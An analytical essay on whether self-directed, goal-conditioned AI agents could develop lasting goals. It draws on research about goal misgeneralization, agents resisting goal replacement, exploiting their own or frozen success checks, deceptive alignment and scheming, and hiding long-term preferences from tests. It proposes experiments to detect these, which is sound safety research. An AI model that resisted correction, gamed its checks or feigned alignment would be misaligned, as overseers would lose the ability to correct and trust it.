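The pressure to follow the sampled goal weakens when the sampler concentrates practice on a few goals. In the four-goal example for MAGELLAN, growing cows took up 85% of practice at one point. A policy that ignored its input and always tried to grow a cow would then have pursued the right goal in most episodes. Training also does nothing to remove preferences that don't reduce reward, such as a preference for one of two equally short routes.

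A policy that takes its goal as an input is easy to redirect, because a new goal changes its behaviour without retraining. But anyone who controls the input can redirect it. SIMA 2's network took instructions from a Gemini task setter during self-improvement and from people afterwards, and the reward, as described, did not depend on who wrote them. An agent that people can safely correct would also have to distinguish authorised instructions from unauthorised ones, and training on self-set goals does not teach it to do this.

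An autotelic agent normally gets its goals from its own goal generator or sampler. A person who overwrites the current goal redirects the agent for one episode, after which these components supply the next goal. A lasting correction has to change the components themselves. Stopping the agent with an instruction is even harder if its goal space has no goal for stopping. IMAGINE's agent practised moving to places, grasping things and growing things, so its response to "stop" would depend on how its network generalised.

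Memory also affects whether an agent keeps pursuing an old goal. A policy that receives only the current state and goal at each step has no record of the old goal to act on. A language-model agent has the history of its old goal in its context, and in the trading test some models kept pursuing the old goal after their prompt changed. Experimenters could test autotelic agents by changing the goal halfway through an episode and counting the steps until the agent's behaviour matches the new goal. They could also compare goals from the generator with goals from a person to find out whether the source makes a difference.

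### Habits that pay under most goals

An agent could still acquire a lasting drive towards something that helps with most of its goals. Suppose a household robot chooses equally often among 100 goals, and 80 of them require a key that opens the cupboards. Fetching the key is useful so often that the robot might learn to fetch it even when its current goal doesn't require it.

To estimate how strongly training would discourage an unnecessary detour for the key, suppose that an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal by the shortest route and that each extra step reduces the reward by 1%. If the detour takes ten steps, the agent gets 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

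| Policy | Average reward on the 80 goals that need the key | Average reward on the other 20 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fetches the key | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Always fetches the key | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fetches it only when the goal needs it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Always fetching the key earns 98% of the available reward, so the robot will probably learn this habit early. The remaining 2% is its only incentive to check the goal first. If the designers don't discount later rewards and the robot has plenty of time, the habit earns the full reward, so nothing in training discourages it.

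A well-conditioned policy need not keep the habit, because its input lets it tell the two kinds of goal apart. Whether it learns to do so depends on training, and the evidence from related experiments is mixed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward.

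The agent had never trained in a maze with spare keys, whereas the household robot regularly practises goals that don't need a key. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a few such cases made a large difference. Agents in the game CoinRun learned to run to the right end of each level, where the coin always was, and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents became much better at going for the coin. An agent that ignored the coin on those levels would lose at most about 2% of its total reward, close to the loss from the key habit.

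Exposure to some exceptions doesn't always remove a shortcut. In one maze experiment, the agent was a mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner. When the experimenters varied the cheese's position within a small region around that corner, the agent still headed for the corner, and it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Episode length can have a similar effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. A shield and a monster destroy each other on contact, so shields eventually stop being useful. In longer episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced situations with no monsters left, behaved almost the same as the 200-step agent.

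How an autotelic agent picks its goals may also determine whether a habit persists. The robot that always fetches the key could learn to leave it alone only by practising the 20 goals that don't need it. But its success rate on those goals is already 100%, so a sampler that follows learning progress in success rates would treat them as mastered and choose them only in its random picks.

A sampler based on *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets, would keep choosing them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret to choose training levels. In its version of the key mazes, levels with ten keys and three chests distinguish an agent that pursues chests from one that values keys for their own sake. Levels with three keys and ten chests mostly don't, because both agents end up opening chests.

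Even a persistent key habit might not amount to a goal. The robot could be repeating a route, or it could be pursuing the key in a way that adapts to obstacles. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction formally by comparing two explanations of a recorded run τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

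Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities of an agent's run. The first is its probability if the system is optimising some reward function, averaged over the possible reward functions using prior weights. The second is its probability if the system is a fixed device that maps situations to actions without optimising anything, averaged over the possible devices in the same way. If the first probability is larger on average but the agent earns little of the intended reward, they say that its goal has misgeneralised. They calculated both probabilities in a small grid world.

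A simpler test for the household robot is to hide the key and assign one of the 20 goals that don't need it. If the robot walks to the usual hook and then turns to its task, it has a habit, but if it searches the house for the key, it has something closer to a drive.

Useful behaviours of this kind can also be habits that don't involve objects, such as always giving an answer, which helps an agent earn reward on every Absolute Zero puzzle. This habit may be the clearest measured candidate for a lasting side effect of training.

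### Resisting a new goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all advanced systems will try to prevent changes to their utility functions, the measures by which they rank outcomes. An agent that plans will judge any proposed change by its present goal. If it wants the cube on the shelf, it has a reason to prevent that goal from being replaced with "cube in tray", because the cube would then end up in the wrong place. Omohundro calls this tendency a drive because it will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He also allows for exceptions. An agent open to blackmail, for instance, might do better by its present goal if it changed its utility function so that it hated giving in.

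An autotelic agent that expects a new goal every episode can still have a reason to resist the replacement, just as an employee who expects to be fired may still object. It has a reason if the replacement would make its current goal less likely to be achieved. If the goal is to have the cube on the shelf when the episode ends, a new goal afterwards makes no difference. A replacement halfway through does make success less likely, so a planning agent would have a reason to resist it or to finish early. If the goal is for the cube to stay on the shelf indefinitely, the next episode's goal is a threat, unless the environment resets and returns the cube to the table anyway.

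An agent might instead protect the sampler that generates its goals. In a talk on the same drives, published by Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro considers a chess program that also plays checkers, and suggests weighing the two games with a single utility function over the outcomes of both. In an autotelic agent, the sampler does this weighing. If a planning agent valued what its sampler produces, such as steady learning, it would have the same reason to protect the sampler that a chess program has to protect its goal of winning. It could then change goals every few minutes and still resist edits to the rule that chooses them. Someone who tested only whether it accepted new goals would wrongly conclude that it was easy to correct.

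For an agent to develop a stable goal of its own, training would have to reward the policy for its effects on later goals, which ordinary training on separate episodes often does not do. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners exploit their influence on their own future inputs. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, where cooperating lowers its reward in the current round but raises it in the next. The agent is supposed to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect. Plain learning algorithms did so, but some others learned to cooperate.

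The result could change when the experimenters added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. A learner that has made its own future easier scores well and gets copied, even though its own training never rewarded it for doing so. Learners trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, also sometimes cooperated without this selection.

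An autotelic agent's results can influence which tasks it gets next. SIMA 2's task setter, for example, chooses new tasks based on the agent's earlier results. An agent that failed at hard tasks might therefore get easier ones. If developers then kept the copies with the highest success on self-set tasks, they would be selecting for agents that fail at hard tasks. Scoring the copies on a fixed set of outside tasks would remove the advantage of getting easier tasks.

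Krueger and colleagues also tried *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated content recommendation system. Developers could rotate the goal generators of autotelic agents in the same way.

### An agent that marks its own work

An agent that learns its own success test might make the test easy to pass, as when the imagined classifier comes to accept a cube leaning on the rim of the tray. In the extreme case, the agent accepts every outcome as a success. It is then very stable, because no experience can give it a reason to change, but it no longer pursues anything.

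How likely this is depends on how the test is trained. IMAGINE's classifier learns from its partner's descriptions and isn't rewarded when the policy succeeds, so its training doesn't push it towards leniency, although it still makes mistakes. The risk is much greater if one reward trains both the policy and the test, since outputting "success" is usually easier than succeeding. The solvers that learned to give the same answer 16 times took this sort of shortcut because they were rewarded for agreeing with themselves.

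Omohundro predicts the opposite behaviour, expecting almost all advanced systems to protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption" as well as their goals. An agent that wants the cube on the shelf has a reason to keep its test strict, because a lenient test would make it stop too early. The two predictions differ because this agent pursues the outcome rather than the reward signal. Reinforcement learning only makes rewarded actions more likely, so it does not determine which kind of agent results.

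Designers can avoid relying on the agent's motives by using a checker that training cannot change. Absolute Zero's Python interpreter is the strongest example, but it works only for problems a program can check. SIMA 2's reward model also stays outside training, and it can judge tasks that a program can't. A frozen judge can't become more lenient, but it keeps its existing mistakes, and a policy that trains against it for long enough may find them. The false rewards described earlier for LMA3 also came from a frozen judge. Regularly comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on recent attempts would show whether the agent had begun to exploit it.

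### What scheming would require

The most worrying kind of stable goal is one that an agent hides. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether training could produce a *schemer*, a model that seeks high reward in training as a way of getting power later, for itself or for other AIs. Hubinger and colleagues described a version of this in 2019, which they called *deceptive alignment*. If a model has a goal that extends past the next update to its weights, an update that changed the goal would stop the model from pursuing it. The model therefore has a reason to behave as its trainers want until the updates stop.

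Carlsmith lists three requirements. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must have a *beyond-episode goal*, meaning it cares about consequences after the episode ends. And it must conclude that getting high reward now will help it gain power and so serve that goal.

Training on self-set goals that last one episode doesn't meet the second requirement by itself. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If a robot's reward depends only on where the cube is after 50 steps, no training update responds to what happens later. Changing the goal every episode also works against a lasting goal, because a policy still trying to put the cube on the shelf would lose reward when the next goal was "cube in tray".

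Long-term goals might arise even without training pressure towards them. Carlsmith points out that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem might still care whether someone solves it later. An agent trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could learn the goal "maximise gold coins over all time", which may earn just as much reward during training.

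Developers can train against such a goal by offering the agent a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalising it when it waits. Carlsmith is optimistic that this can work before a model understands its situation. After that, a scheming model could take the coins now to hide its preference for more later. A small robot controller is unlikely ever to understand its situation, but Absolute Zero trains language models, whose pretraining text includes descriptions of how developers train them.

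The criterion that selects an autotelic agent's goals is a better candidate for a long-term goal than the goals themselves. In one of Carlsmith's stories, a scientist AI gradually forms the goal of "understanding as much about the universe as I can", then realises that playing along with training will best serve that goal. Autotelic systems are driven by something that resembles curiosity, which has no natural time limit.

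In ordinary training, curiosity usually lowers a model's reward, because a curious model sometimes neglects its task. Carlsmith therefore thinks that training that leaves little room for less-than-maximal reward would tend to remove curiosity, unless the model had begun to scheme. In systems like MAGELLAN, curiosity is a formula outside the policy, so it can't directly become the policy's motive. But if developers trained a single network to choose what to learn and rewarded it for how much it learned, training would favour curiosity.

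Carlsmith also contrasts two pictures of how a model pursues goals. In the "clean" picture, a general goal-pursuing engine works on whatever goal is in a separate slot. In the "messy" picture, goals, habits and abilities are tangled together, as they seem to be in people, and a small change to the weights may not be enough to turn a harmless model into a schemer. A goal-conditioned policy is unusually close to the clean picture because it takes its goal as an input. Practice on thousands of goals trains the engine but leaves the slot open. That makes it easier for people to give the agent a harmless goal, but scheming would need the same engine, and the practice would also help the agent pursue a harmful long-term goal if one ended up in the slot.

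### Designs that would carry a goal over

Several changes that developers might make for ordinary reasons would weaken the protection of short, separate episodes:

- *Memory.* A goal in a note, like those that Szeider's agents left for their next cycle, could outlast the cycle without any change to the weights. This kind of persistence is easier to manage than a goal in the weights, since people can read the notes and delete them, but only if somebody checks, which nobody did for two weeks in the OpenClaw configuration incident.
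- *Long episodes and worlds that never reset.* An agent whose reward depends on the state of a house a month from now has a reason to care about the whole month. It may also have a reason to prevent anyone from replacing its goal during that time. Carlsmith notes that this still puts no direct pressure on it to care about the distant future. He nevertheless thinks beyond-episode goals become somewhat more likely, partly because the model gets more practice at reasoning about long-term consequences.
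- *Projects made of smaller goals.* A generator might divide one large aim, such as running a laboratory, into a new goal for each episode. The episode goals would change while the project stayed the same, and the component that held the project would have a goal longer than any episode.
- *Rewards for later usefulness.* Absolute Zero's proposer earns its reward from eight attempts in the same training step. If developers instead rewarded it for how much the solver had improved a thousand steps later, training would directly teach it to shape its own future.

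An agent may carry a goal over without pursuing it steadily. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that current agents still struggle to stay committed to a goal over the long term and are vulnerable to distraction, accumulated errors and drift inherited from other agents. This limits the danger for now, but developers are trying to fix it because useful long-running agents need to stay on task.

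Developers could test for a preference over future goals before adding any of these features. In some episodes, the agent could press a button that slightly reduces its current reward and sets its next goal. An agent that treats each goal as an input and cares only about the current episode should never press it. An agent that repeatedly gave up reward to get the same kind of goal, or to keep its sampler from changing, would have a preference that extends beyond the episode. As with Carlsmith's coin test, a model that understood its situation might leave the button alone to hide that preference, so the test is most informative early in training.
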